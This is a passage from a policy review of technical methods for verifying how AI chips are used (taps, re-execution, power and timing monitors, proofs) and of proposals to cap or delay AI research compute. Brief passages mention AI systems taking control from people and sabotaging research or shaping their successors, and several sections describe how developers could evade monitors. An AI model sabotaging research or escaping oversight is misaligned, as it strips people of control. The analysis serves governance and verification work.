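The chip seller's records may reveal chips that a developer left off its list, but they can't show what the listed chips were doing. An inspector who visits the data centre without special tools can learn almost nothing about what a server is computing. According to Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, rules on training compute rely on self-reports because nobody has a technical method for verifying training. Several research groups are now working on parts of such a method.

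### Snapshots that the developer has to explain

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out a plan whose main parts recur in later proposals. (Chinchilla is a language model from the AI company DeepMind.) The plan works like this:

1. The chip's firmware, its built-in control software, occasionally saves a snapshot of whatever part of a model is in the chip's memory. A hardware feature confirms that the chip is running this firmware.
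2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random and read their snapshots. For each snapshot, the developer must produce the matching transcript.
4. The two sides together re-run enough of the training to check that the transcript would have led to that snapshot.

The developer still describes its own work, but it has to account for snapshots it didn't select. If it can't match a snapshot to a declared run, the inspectors have found an undeclared run. Shavit adds supply-chain tracking so that the developer can't run the forbidden job on unregistered chips.

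Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and uses 1,000 of them for a hidden run. Inspectors who examine 299 random chips have a 95% chance of picking at least one that took part. If the developer is in a hurry and uses 10,000 chips, the inspectors need to examine only 29 for the same chance.

Shavit presents the plan as a set of open problems rather than a finished design. Owners already have hundreds of thousands of AI chips that lack the necessary security features, and adding those features may be impossible. A training run small enough to fit on those chips would escape monitoring. The plan also does nothing about a forbidden model once it exists, since anyone with the file can copy it undetected.

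### Six layers of evidence

Baker, Kulp and colleagues widened the search in 2025 to anything that could show how a large group of AI chips is being used. Baker and colleagues arrived at six layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance without the others. The last column below adds how a developer might interfere:

| Layer | What it provides | The developer's influence |
|---|---|---|
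| Security features in the chips | Records of what each chip ran | Owns the chips and can attack them physically |
| Network taps | Copies or codes of the data passing between chips | Houses the taps, but inspectors can supply and guard them |
| Analogue sensors | Power use and other physical signals | Houses the sensors and declares the jobs that should explain the readings |
| Whistleblowers | What staff know | Employs them |
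| Interviews | What staff will say when asked | Employs them and can coach them |
| National intelligence | Informants, hacking, intercepted messages | Can only try to hide |

Intelligence work is the only method that needs no cooperation from the developer, but outsiders find its evidence hard to check. Taps and sensors can be independent of the developer if someone else makes, installs and monitors them. Security features in the chip depend on the chip's manufacturer as well as its owner.

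The three personnel-based layers could start soonest, but nobody can measure in advance how loyal the staff who know about a breach will be. Baker and colleagues expect the three technical layers to remain open to circumvention until researchers make substantial progress.

### Re-running a sample

Re-execution checks jobs the developer has declared. For a training run, the inspector takes one saved version of the model, uses the developer's code to train it briefly on the next portion of data, and compares the result with the next saved version. The inspector picks the sample and should control the computer that repeats it, but the developer supplies all the inputs.

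The odds given earlier for sampling a job log assumed that an auditor recognises every false entry they check. Without that assumption, the formula is:

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − false share × recognition rate) ^ number of checks

With a recognition rate of 100%, it gives:

| False share of the records | 100 checks | 1,000 checks | 10,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.4% | Almost certain | Almost certain |
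| 1% | 63% | Almost certain | Almost certain |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | Almost certain |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

To have a 95% chance of catching at least one false record, an inspector needs roughly 3 ÷ (share of records that are false × share of false records the inspector recognises) checks, however long the log is. A run of 10^25 FLOP would take up about 0.12% of a year's capacity at a company with 660,000 H100s. If the company disguised that run as other work, 2,500 checks would probably expose it, or 5,000 if the inspector recognised only half of the false records.

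That many checks would take little compute. If each one repeats a minute of a job that ran on 8,000 chips, it uses 133 GPU-hours. All 2,500 checks would use about 333,000 GPU-hours, or 0.006% of what the company's chips provide in a year. A separate cluster of about 40 H100s could run them all within a year.

The recognition rate is the main difficulty. A developer could save the files from an old, legitimate training run and resubmit them as this month's work while the chips did something else, and every segment would re-run correctly. One defence is for the inspector to issue a fresh random number at the start of each run and require the developer to use it to set the order of the training data, so that the files can't be older than the number. But the developer could still pad the hours of a real job, as it could in compute accounting. Baker and colleagues list detecting fake code and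 data, and estimating how efficiently a job could run, as open research questions.

Re-running a developer's work may not reproduce the original results exactly, even if the developer reported it honestly. Chips round numbers as they calculate, and a different arrangement of chips may add the same numbers in a different order, which can change the last digits. These small differences can grow with each training step. The inspector therefore has to accept some mismatch, and a developer can try to hide misreported work within that tolerance.

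### Network taps and records fixed in advance

Re-execution can't test a job that the developer never declared. A network tap can help because it records traffic whether or not the developer has mentioned the job that produced it. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes a system built around such taps. It is a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit organisation, and it has rival states in mind:

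1. Taps on the cables copy the data passing between the developer's machines.
2. Each tap turns the data into a hash and signs it. Only the hashes go to the inspector, and the developer stores the data.
3. Later, the inspector picks hashes at random. The developer must enter the matching data into a sealed computer system on the site.
4. That system re-runs the work to see whether a permitted job explains the traffic, and gives an answer in a format that both sides agreed beforehand.

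CoIn, the audit of hidden tokens, also samples from records fixed in advance, but its list is compiled by the provider rather than, as here, by the inspector's equipment.

The taps would have fixed functions and no software to hack. Cankaya would build them in duplicate from different supply chains and compare their output. People would still have to guard the cabling and control who enters the building, because a developer could otherwise bypass the taps by routing a cable around them.

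False alarms could undermine the system. Cankaya expects it to screen millions of workloads a day. If one in a million produced a mismatch because of a faulty chip or a stray bit of data, the inspector would get several false alarms every day, and a developer caught cheating could claim that the mismatch was another one. Cankaya proposes measuring the normal error rate first and agreeing on steps for investigating a mismatch, with more disclosure at each step until the two sides know the cause.

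A network tap can't detect computation while it sends no traffic, but a hidden job must eventually send its results somewhere. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a 2026 proposal, relies on this. It would isolate the developer's machines so that all traffic passes through the inspector's device. The inspector would then test how well a permitted computation predicts randomly chosen outputs. Any part the computation can't predict could be used to smuggle information out.

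Suppose a site sends out a billion tokens a day, and permitted work explains all but 0.01 bits of each. That leaves 10 million unexplained bits a day. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 800 billion bits, so smuggling it out through the unexplained bits would take about 219 years. At 1 unexplained bit per token, it would take a little over two years.

The same allowance would let out a 1,000-character message in just over a minute, and that might be enough to report which of two secret experiments worked better. Limiting outgoing traffic therefore protects much better against a hidden model leaving the building than against hidden research. It also doesn't give a regulator a usage figure, since the undeclared work may still take place. Incoming traffic needs limits too, because a developer that trained a model elsewhere could hide updates to it in a large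 video stream.

### Leaving no room in memory

A chip can't work on a model without holding at least part of it in memory. An inspector can therefore look for hidden work by sending the chip enough random data to fill its memory, then asking for a hash of all of it within a strict time limit. Because random data can't be compressed, a chip with 80 GB of memory that had kept 20 GB of a hidden model would be missing 20 GB of the random data. It couldn't calculate the right answer in time unless it fetched the missing data from another machine, which a tap on the cable could reveal.

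The test shows that the memory held nothing else at that moment, but not what the chip did an hour earlier. It also interrupts a hidden job, which would have to use monitored cables to reload the data it lost.

Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* reports first experiments on Nvidia's H200 chips and estimates how long a wipe would take on a newer system, the GB200. A full wipe would take about 24 hours, because writing to disks is slow. Skipping the disks would reduce this to about 43 minutes. The shorter wipe would use 1% of the machine's time if done every three days, while a full wipe would use the same share if done every 100 days. Skipping the disks leaves an obvious hiding place, so an inspector would want the developer to remove them or put them behind a tap.

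Amodo Design treats memory wipes as an addition to taps and re-execution. Software-only methods are less developed. *Notes on software based compute usage verification* warns that it probably contains major errors.

### Timing the answers

Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, look for hidden work by giving a chip a task and timing it. A chip that is busy with something else will answer late. The method assumes that the developer may have altered both the chip and the computer it sits in, so it ignores whatever usage figures they report. It uses four kinds of task:

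- Search puzzles, which take many parallel attempts to solve.
- Chains of calculations in which each step needs the result of the one before, so extra processors don't help.
- Large matrix multiplications, which use the same circuits as AI models. Over 90% of a language model's arithmetic is of this kind.
- Memory tests, which check from the speed of the answer whether data is on the chip itself or somewhere slower.

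The inspector sends fresh random tasks at intervals, checks the answers and compares the average time with a maximum. Suppose a task takes 2 seconds on an idle chip and the maximum is 2.5 seconds. A hidden job using 40% of the chip would raise the time to about 3.3 seconds and fail the test, but one using 10% would raise it to about 2.2 seconds and pass.

Monfared and colleagues ran the tasks alongside realistic work, such as a language model answering requests, and found that shifts in timing and memory delays gave meaningful signs of how busy the chip was. They describe the measurements as rough indicators that are not secure against a determined cheat, and report that the search puzzles in particular considerably increase power use and heat.

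A slow answer doesn't show what work caused the delay, so the method is most useful for time that the developer reports as idle. In the audit of 100,000 chips described earlier, repairs and shutdowns accounted for 2.2 million GPU-hours a month. Random timing tests could check whether chips reported as idle but still switched on were running any work.

The developer might pause a hidden job whenever a task arrives. If tasks took 2 seconds out of every minute, the job would lose only about 3% of its time. The memory test makes this harder, because the paused job still has to be stored somewhere. Monfared and colleagues also argue that a developer would struggle to pass the matrix tasks to ordinary processors, small chips or a distant cloud. An identical chip in the next rack may be a better substitute, so the inspector has to know which chip is running the tasks.

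### A coil around the power cable

Power sensors depend even less on the developer's equipment. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around a cable and measures its current without cutting into it. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current while a GPU was idle, training a model or answering requests.

The software learned only what permitted work looked like, which in this test meant idling and answering requests. It flagged anything unfamiliar, so it needed no examples of cheating. It caught at least 99.9% of the short stretches of recording that contained training, even when Kimpson disguised the training in five ways. In one test that alternated training with permitted work, it detected the training on all 188 occasions, with a median delay of 3 seconds.

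It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but at that rate 100,000 chips would produce about 8 million false alarms a month. An inspector could ignore most of them, since a large hidden run should set off alarms on thousands of chips for weeks.

The monitor depends heavily on the recording it learns from. When Kimpson left idle time out of that recording, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle, which is an obvious error. But if the operator secretly trained a model during the recording, the monitor could learn to treat training as normal. It might then miss hidden training while raising no alarms on permitted work. The inspector therefore has to control both the coil and what runs on the chip during the recording.

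Kimpson's result is very useful for a site that is allowed to serve customers but not to train. It is less useful for a developer that is allowed to train up to a limit, because the monitor would have to distinguish declared training runs from undeclared ones. Measuring the current also doesn't give an exact count of operations.

### Chips that vouch for themselves

Shavit's plan depends on reliable attestation, in which the chip uses a secret key from the factory to sign a statement about what it is or what software it has loaded. Many processors also have a trusted execution environment, a sealed area meant to protect code and data even from the machine's owner. Nvidia calls its version Confidential Computing.

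Security features of this kind are already common. Baker and colleagues think these features could ultimately leave the smallest margin of error, because a chip has direct access to its own work. But Monfared and colleagues point out that even the H100 has no sealed usage log, and that someone with full control of the host computer can reset or forge its counters. Researchers have repeatedly broken the sealed areas in Intel's and AMD's processors, and Nvidia says its protection doesn't cover advanced physical attacks. A cloud customer who wants privacy may accept that exception, but a regulator would find it harder to accept because the developer under the cap has the chips in its own building and can take as long as it likes to open one.

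Attestation also moves trust from the developer to the manufacturer. An American regulator checking an American company might accept that. But Cankaya doubts that rival states would trust a commercial supplier to resist its own government or a foreign one, and so avoids relying on trusted execution environments.

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would put a separate secure device beside the AI chip to check its traffic and, in some designs, to enforce rules. Baker and colleagues group it with network taps. Simple taps could be added to existing equipment, but the strongest flexHEG designs need new hardware. A device that can also switch a chip off would restore the gate described earlier. Baker and colleagues are wary of combining checking and shutoff in one device, because whoever controlled it could abuse it. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutoff.

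Zero-knowledge proofs may eventually replace some of this trust in hardware. Such a proof lets a checker confirm that a computation was done correctly without seeing the private data behind it. In 2023, Shavit dismissed these proofs for large training runs because they were far too slow. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports on a prototype that can prove a particular language model produced a particular reply. Anthropic and its partners tested it on a model with 400 billion parameters. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 MB, and a checker can verify it in about 20 seconds.

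Generating proofs takes about 72 times as much chip time as producing the replies, and 94 times under the heaviest load in the tests. Proving every reply is therefore impractical, but a provider could prove a random sample. Proving one reply in 7,200 would add about 1% to its chip time. A service that sends 10 million replies a day would produce nearly 1,400 proofs daily, enough for a 95% chance of catching a provider that used a different model for 0.22% of its replies.

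FlashProve does not guarantee that its running code exactly matches the published mathematics. It proves only that the declared model wrote the sampled replies. It doesn't cover training, nor would it detect other jobs the provider ran on other chips.

### Is a total enough?

A chip count or a power meter gives a total, while taps and snapshots can identify individual jobs. Cankaya argues that totals, such as the FLOP used to train a model or the share of compute that goes to training, are too coarse to stop a state from developing or using AI in secret. The rules Cankaya has in mind include approving each model before anyone uses it and banning certain uses. Two sites could have the same totals even if only one obeyed these rules, so the system has to capture every workload in enough detail to tell it apart from all others.

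Other proposals require much less detail. The EU's threshold requires one total per model, and Dean and Larsen's proposed disclosures give totals for each category of work. Shavit lists total training compute among the properties worth checking because it has been a guide to what a model can do.

Much of this disagreement arises because each side wants to enforce different rules. For a small site, total compute can be enough to rule out a forbidden training run, just as billing records can show that a cloud customer rented too few chips for one. But the 100,000 chips in the earlier example could perform more than 10^27 FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation. The same total could come from one training run, a hundred runs of 10^25 FLOP or no training at all.

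A cap on a single training run is therefore a rule about individual jobs, even though it looks like a rule about a total. So is a cap on research as a share of a company's compute, because someone has to decide which jobs were research. Only a cap on all the compute a company uses can be enforced using totals alone. Cankaya is right about most of the caps under discussion, but a government that can verify only totals could choose a cap on total compute.

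### Secrets, costs and tools that aren't ready

More detailed evidence exposes more secrets. A chip count reveals little that a competitor couldn't guess, but re-running a training job requires access to the model, the data and the code, which are most of what an AI company has to protect. Arms control has the same problem, because an inspection thorough enough to prove that a country has no extra missiles may also show its rival where to aim. States have sometimes accepted this risk. Shavit notes that Russia allowed random American inspections of its missiles under the START treaties in exchange for assurance that the US was keeping to the same limits.

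Most technical proposals are meant to allow checks without exposing the developer's secrets. In Cankaya's system, confidential data never leaves the building, even in encrypted form. If each of 2,500 checks returned only "pass" or "fail", they would reveal at most 2,500 bits, compared with the 800 billion bits in the model from the earlier example. The developer also receives a copy of whatever a tap sends out and can recalculate the hashes, so it would notice if the tap sent anything else.

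But the model and data still have to enter the sealed system for the check. If the inspector's side has tampered with that system, it could steal everything at once, while tampering by the developer's side could make the system return "pass" every time. Cankaya proposes keeping the parts that each side must trust very small and repeating calculations on separate machines. Critics of similar plans still expect algorithms and customers' information to leak. Zero-knowledge proofs would be better if they took little enough computation to be practical, because the secrets could stay on the developer's own machines.

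A regulator working within one country has a somewhat easier task. It can take inspectors to court if they leak confidential information, and it doesn't face a government that can tamper with chips in the factory. The developer will still worry about that information reaching competitors, particularly if inspectors later go to work for them.

Cankaya thinks that governments and companies will accept a monitoring system only if it costs less than 10% of the price of the equipment it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For a data centre with $3 billion of equipment, those limits are $300 million and $30 million. Repeating only a random sample of the calculations keeps that part of the system cheap, as the re-execution example showed. Taps on every important cable, guards and a secure room for the checks will probably cost much more, but nobody has yet tested this by equipping a large data centre.

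Estimates of readiness have changed less than the research might suggest. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) judged that states could verify rules on data centres within a few years with serious effort. One scheme would need specialised monitoring hardware in the data centres and a separate, mutually verified data centre for confidential checks. Since then, Cankaya has drafted a design that could in principle use off-the-shelf parts, and researchers have tested individual components, namely power sensors, timing tasks, memory wipes and proofs of single replies. In November 2026, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, by Shih, Song and colleagues, was still exploring what the two countries might be able to verify together.

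David (in Somerville) concludes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (December 2026) that the tools aren't ready to deploy. David isn't an expert and used AI heavily in the research, but Baker and colleagues reached much the same view of the technical layers a year earlier. David argues that if governments agreed to pause training today, they would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres restart for permitted work.

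A cap permits some work from the start, so it needs those tools sooner than a pause does. Until they exist, a regulator could use the cruder method of limiting the machines. To hold a developer to half of its present compute, inspectors could switch off half of its chips, seal the racks and check the seals at random times. They would not need the developer's usage figures, but they would not know what the other half of the chips was doing.

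## How would a cap on a company's AI research compute be enforced?

To enforce a cap on research compute, someone has to find out what each job was for. The cap changes what a developer's chips do but leaves them running, so sealed racks can't enforce it. Switching off half of the chips would reduce all of the developer's work, including work that isn't research.

The AI Futures Project published a detailed plan for enforcing such a cap in November 2026. Dean and Larsen ask AI companies to make verified compute allocation disclosures (VCAD), which are regular, externally audited reports of how a company used its compute. Companies would then limit the share of compute that goes to capabilities R&D. Dean and Larsen published quickly because they consider the matter urgent, and they aren't very confident in any single detail. But the wider debate needs details, and Leicht (2026) complains in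 *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what "pacing", or deliberately slowing AI development, would mean in practice. Leicht expects policymakers to adopt a flawed version unless someone works out how to define and enforce pacing.

### Why limit research?

Dean and Larsen worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building better ones. They think this could lead to an "intelligence explosion", a period of extremely fast progress, and that AI systems could take control from people.

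A regulator could try to prevent this by delaying large training runs. Lifland argues that this isn't enough, because researchers would keep finding better methods. Suppose a regulator holds up a training run for six months while the company's experiments halve the compute needed for a given result. When the run finally starts, it will achieve as much as a run twice its size would have six months earlier. Lifland calls this build-up of unused progress a "software overhang", and adds that China could steal the new methods in the meantime. A cap on all capabilities research would slow the experiments as well as the training runs.

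Dean and Larsen illustrate the change with an invented company:

| Use of compute | Before pacing | After pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Customer service that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer service | 19% | 51% |
| Non-capabilities R&D, such as safety research | 4% | 11% |
| Classifiers that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The share of compute that improves capabilities (the top two rows) falls from 66% to 20%. About 70% of the freed compute goes to customers, so the company could earn money from it if there were enough demand.

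### How much time a 15% cap might buy

Dean and Larsen analyse a stricter cap than the one in their illustration. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year.

The estimate depends on how much a loss of compute slows research and how much work remains when the cap begins. A simple version of the calculation is:

delay = time the remaining work would have taken × (slowdown factor − 1)

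If the remaining work would have taken 12 months and the cap doubles that time, the delay is 12 months. If the remaining work would have taken only four months, the cap would have to quadruple that time to cause the same delay. The same cap would therefore delay the work less if it started later.

A company that goes from 66% to 15% keeps less than a quarter of its former capabilities compute, but its research would probably slow by less than that, because it would drop its least promising experiments first. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* makes the related point that each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the one before, so a company that gives up a large share of its compute falls back less than one might expect.

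A cap set as a percentage of total compute also loosens as a company buys more chips. If the company's total compute doubled every year, 15% of the new total would equal 66% of the original total after a little over two years. A regulator that wanted a lasting effect would have to lower the percentage or set the cap in GPU-hours.

Dean and Larsen think a one-year delay is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use the time to set up something more durable.

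A year is also longer than the American lead over China, which ChinaTalk puts at six to seven months. China might still not overtake the US, because Chinese developers progress partly by copying and learning from American models. ChinaTalk estimates that they would otherwise be 13 to 14 months behind. It expects limits on American compute to erase much of the lead, but probably not all of it.

### What each log entry contains

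Besides the basic details of each job, such as its GPU-hours, the log would contain information that depends on the kind of work:

| Kind of work | What else the company records |
|---|---|
| R&D | The owner, the code and datasets, any jobs or AI agents it started, and the agent that started it |
| Serving customers | The customer's account, the model, the number of tokens, the conversation, and whether it feeds into training |
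| Internal use of models | The same, plus any research jobs the model launched |
| Monitoring | The owner, the model, the tokens, the text it checked, and the jobs it was watching |

The links between entries are particularly useful when AI agents do much of the research. If an agent starts 200 small jobs overnight, an auditor can trace them to the project that launched the agent instead of working out the purpose of each job.

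Auditors can also compare linked entries. In Dean and Larsen's invented sample, one customer's job and one misuse classifier both show 41 million tokens, as they should if the classifier read everything in that job. The company would have to explain a large difference.

The log omits conversations when the company has agreed not to keep the customer's data. For those jobs, the auditor has the account, the model and the token count but can't read what the customer asked for. This gap in the evidence is bigger after pacing, when customers use more than half of the compute.

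The company also has to estimate idle compute, which includes chips that are spare, under repair or in new racks not yet in use. At 7% of the total, idle compute is nearly half as large as a 15% research allowance. An auditor should therefore test the idle figure as carefully as the research figure, for example with the timing tests described earlier.

### Deciding what counts as capabilities research

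The number of GPU-hours a company used has a correct value, even if nobody can find it. Deciding which of those hours count as AI research is harder, because two honest people can read the same complete log and disagree.

Dean and Larsen's definition of capabilities compute includes any compute with a positive effect on capabilities, even if the work also makes AI safer. The clearest cases are experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering training data, training more capable models, and any internal use of models that supports these.

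Other cases are less clear:

- A company trains a model to follow instructions more reliably. The model does less harm by accident, but it also becomes a better product.
- Researchers study a model's internal workings to detect deception, and discover why it makes mistakes in maths.
- A team builds a test for dangerous skills. Another team later uses the test to choose between two training methods.

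Under the broad definition, the first project counts as capabilities research from the start. The second starts to count when someone uses the discovery to improve a model, and the third when the other team borrows the test.

In another hard case from the invented sample, an employee's research job uses 12,400 GPU-hours, and its listed files are an evaluation script and a set of reinforcement-learning environments, which are practice tasks for a model. The employee might have been testing a finished model or preparing to train a better one. An auditor couldn't tell which from the file names and would have to read the code or interview the employee.

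The definitions also overlap. Capabilities compute has "any" positive effect on capabilities, while non-capabilities R&D has "minimal" effects, so a project with a small positive effect fits both. If a third of the non-capabilities R&D in the example fell into this overlap, the company could honestly report a capabilities share of either 20% or nearly 24%.

Dean and Larsen say the exact definition of research compute matters little, provided that companies can't use supposedly harmless compute in ways that greatly improve capabilities. That is a sensible test for the purpose of the rule, but a company with a 15% limit also needs a precise definition to know whether it is at 14% or 16%.

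Under a strict definition, safety work that also improves capabilities counts towards the 15%, so it has to compete with ordinary capabilities research for the same allowance. A company might then drop some of its most practical safety work and choose projects that clearly don't improve capabilities.

Large companies run too many jobs for people to classify by hand, so Dean and Larsen suggest using a mixture of AI and human reviewers. Random mistakes in both directions can cancel out. Suppose the true capabilities share is 20%, and the AI classifier misses 10% of those hours but wrongly includes 2.5% of all other hours. The reported share is:

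(20% × 0.9) + (80% × 0.025) = 18% + 2% = 20%

The total is correct even though 4% of all hours are in the wrong category, because the errors cancel out. But if the company's staff review only the jobs that count against its cap, they will remove the 2% of hours that were wrongly counted and miss the 2% that were wrongly left out, so the reported share will fall from 20% to 18%. Auditors should therefore sample both the jobs that count against the cap and those that don't.

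### Publishing the figures

The company would publish a report, perhaps every two weeks, giving its overall compute allocation and explaining how it arrived at the figures. It would also list problems the auditor couldn't resolve, estimate the error rate, and describe perhaps 30 of its non-capabilities projects, chosen at random with larger projects more likely to be picked.

If 10% of the compute under non-capabilities R&D belongs elsewhere, 30 descriptions have a 96% chance of including at least one misfiled project. If only 1% belongs elsewhere, the chance is 26%, but at least one misfiled project is almost certain to appear over a year of reports. Outside researchers could then object to a project that sounded like capabilities work, but they would have to recognise it from the company's own description. The sample also wouldn't include anything filed under customer service or idle time.

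The rule also needs to specify the period over which the 15% applies. If it applied to the yearly average, a company could devote all of its compute to capabilities research for nearly eight weeks and none for the rest of the year. If it applied to every two-week report, a company with 100,000 identical chips could use an average of at most 15,000 for this work in any reporting period. That would rule out the largest training runs or make them take much longer.

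Dean and Larsen want companies to publish through a channel that carries penalties for false reports. They would start with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, even though the law's penalties are small. There is some reason to doubt that companies would take this channel seriously. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Anthropic wrote a document to comply with SB 53 that is separate from its own safety policy, and regards the first as written for the law and the second as "for real".

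Dean and Larsen would therefore move the figures into financial disclosures or a dedicated regulation as soon as possible. Financial disclosures are a stronger channel once a company has public shareholders, because misleading investors carries much greater liability. That liability would also apply to Anthropic after its anticipated stock market listing, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* mentions.

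Congress could also add compute figures to reports that companies would already have to file. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues describe the FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 bill that would require developers to send the Department of Commerce regular confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI. Confidential reports would let officials check whether a company was keeping to a cap, but competitors and the public couldn't check.

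Dean and Larsen expect legal liability to make the reported figures more accurate even before anyone audits them. A chief executive and board who might have to answer for a false report would want their own staff to check it first.

### How far below 15% would a company have to stay?

An outside auditor would verify each report, but Dean and Larsen argue that the basic version of their plan isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown. A company that only publishes its allocation already has some reason to make it look better than it is, and a binding cap would make that reason much stronger.

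They concede that staff may misclassify work, a company may benefit from compute outside its own systems, executives may lie, and employees may conspire without their leaders' knowledge. The first two especially worry them because neither requires an outright lie, so they recommend that each report explicitly deny both. The executives who sign the report then have specific claims to check, which a prosecutor could try to disprove.

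Dean and Larsen argue that, with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even if companies had strong reasons to cheat. To do so, auditors would need good evidence about both chips missing from the list and the purpose of the listed jobs. In the earlier audit of 100,000 chips, 5% of the hours remained unexplained. If all of those hours had gone to capabilities research, they would account for most of a 6% error even if every listed job had been classified correctly.

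A regulator would also have to define what the 6% is a share of, because the safety margin depends on it. To be sure that the true share is no more than 15%, a company would have to declare no more than this:

| Meaning of a 6% error | Highest safe declaration |
|---|---|
| Capabilities compute is up to 6% larger than declared | 14.2% |
| Unreported capabilities compute equals up to 6% of the reported total | 9.9% |
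| Up to 6% of all compute is in the wrong category | 9% |

In the last row, the regulator subtracts the 6-point error from the 15% cap and accepts declarations up to 9%. An honest company with perfect records would have to give up two-fifths of its allowance because of the auditor's uncertainty. If the regulator accepted declarations up to 15% instead, the true share could be 21%, slightly more than in Dean and Larsen's illustration of a paced company. If the error were 15 percentage points, even a company that declared no capabilities research could be at the limit.

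A cap meant to slow research can tolerate errors that would ruin a ban on particular models. Even 21% would be less than a third of the original 66%, so most of the slowdown would remain, whereas an error of the same size could hide an entire forbidden training run. But the errors under a cap would have to be similar across companies, or the companies with the loosest records would get ahead.

### Restricting which models do the research

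A deployment lag is a different way to slow recursive self-improvement. elifland and romeo define an X-month lag as a rule that a company may do AI research only with models that are at least X months old, or no more capable than its models were X months ago. Under a freeze, the company may not use any model above a fixed level of capability for that research.

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger prefers blocking internal deployment to reallocating compute, mostly as part of a system in which a company couldn't use a new model internally if it failed a risk assessment. A compute cap offers no such protection, since a company could stay below 15% while its least trustworthy model did all the research. The AI Futures Project has itself suggested a lag of perhaps nine months, partly because it would delay when AI systems could sabotage research or shape their successors to suit themselves.

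On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a much shorter wait. According to Common Dreams, companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using new models to develop more advanced ones. The Greek outlet InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to try a wait of 14 days.

Usage is easier to classify under a lag, which delays the use of new models for AI research, than under a cap. With a lag, the auditor has to establish which model did the work and whether the work was AI research, but not whether the research improved safety or capabilities. If the rule blocked all internal use of a new model, the auditor would only have to establish which model did the work.

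Checking that the records are complete is just as hard for a lag as for a cap. Lifland points out that an auditor would have to account for all of the company's compute to be sure none of it was running a restricted model. The auditor would also have to distinguish internal from customer use, and make sure the company wasn't relying on research by models that it or its competitors had already released. For these reasons, Lifland thinks lags need VCAD as well.

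A cap slows research immediately, however much AI systems contribute to it. A lag has little effect while people still do most of the important work, but its effect grows as newer models take over. elifland and romeo think caps are about as good as lags or slightly better, though they say they may change their minds. Politics aside, they would combine the two to get an immediate slowdown from the cap and longer-term benefits from the lag. If one were much easier to get adopted, they would support that one.

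### Waiting for evidence of danger

Dean and Larsen's cap would apply whether or not anyone had found a dangerous model. Tim Fist and Saif Khan, of the Institute for Progress, prefer to wait for a trigger before intervening. Under the plan from Fist and colleagues, the government would first define the point at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. Companies that passed that point would get incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI.

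Fist and colleagues aren't sure that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks, so they look for policies that would do little harm if the danger never comes. A permanent 15% cap does badly on some of their criteria. They want to target only work that could cause serious and irreversible harm, but Dean and Larsen's definition covers anything that makes AI more capable. They also want a policy to do little harm if automated research proves unlikely, but a cap would delay useful improvements either way. However, the cap could help speed up the use of existing AI, which they also want, by freeing compute for customers.

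If a cap applies only once a company crosses a threshold, someone must check whether it has crossed the threshold, in addition to auditing how it used its compute. That check may rely on tests of a model that only its developer can access, so others would have to trust the results. A company near the threshold would have a reason to test less thoroughly. The cap might also apply to only some companies, or only in some weeks, which would make it harder to track from two-weekly reports.

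The two sides agree more about what to do now. Lifland argues that even a conditional system needs verified compute records, because the government must be able to confirm that a company has slowed down after a trigger. Fist and colleagues warn that their preferred form of pacing will be impossible without preparation, and they recommend faster work on verification technology. However, they would legally require companies to publish information only on matters related to risk management, not on how far they have automated their research.

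### Agreements between competitors

A company that caps its own research may lose ground to competitors that don't. They could avoid this by all agreeing on a cap, but in the US that agreement could be illegal. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing and bare limits on output, as illegal without examining their effects. They judge others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.

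If three AI companies agreed to keep capabilities research below 15% of their compute, they could argue that they weren't limiting output, because in Dean and Larsen's example the share of compute for customers rises from 21% to 52%. But Holland & Knight warns that an agreement to limit the quality or pace of production could also count as limiting output, and this one would make customers wait longer for better models. If a court decided the agreement was a bare limit on output, its safety benefits probably wouldn't make it legal.

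Existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection from antitrust law, according to Holland & Knight, so companies would probably need government involvement or a new law. Amodei has said that some forms of coordination will need government support, such as mediation or antitrust waivers. A cap that Congress imposed on every company would avoid the antitrust problem, because it wouldn't be an agreement between competitors.

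Holland & Knight thinks a court would view companies more favorably if they invested jointly in safety research but set their own development schedules. VCAD could fit that description, because companies could agree on a reporting format while each chose its own cap. Dean and Larsen hope that reliable reports would encourage a "race to the top". But competitors could learn a lot about each other's plans from detailed figures every two weeks, and antitrust lawyers would probably want to examine that too.

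### What companies have offered

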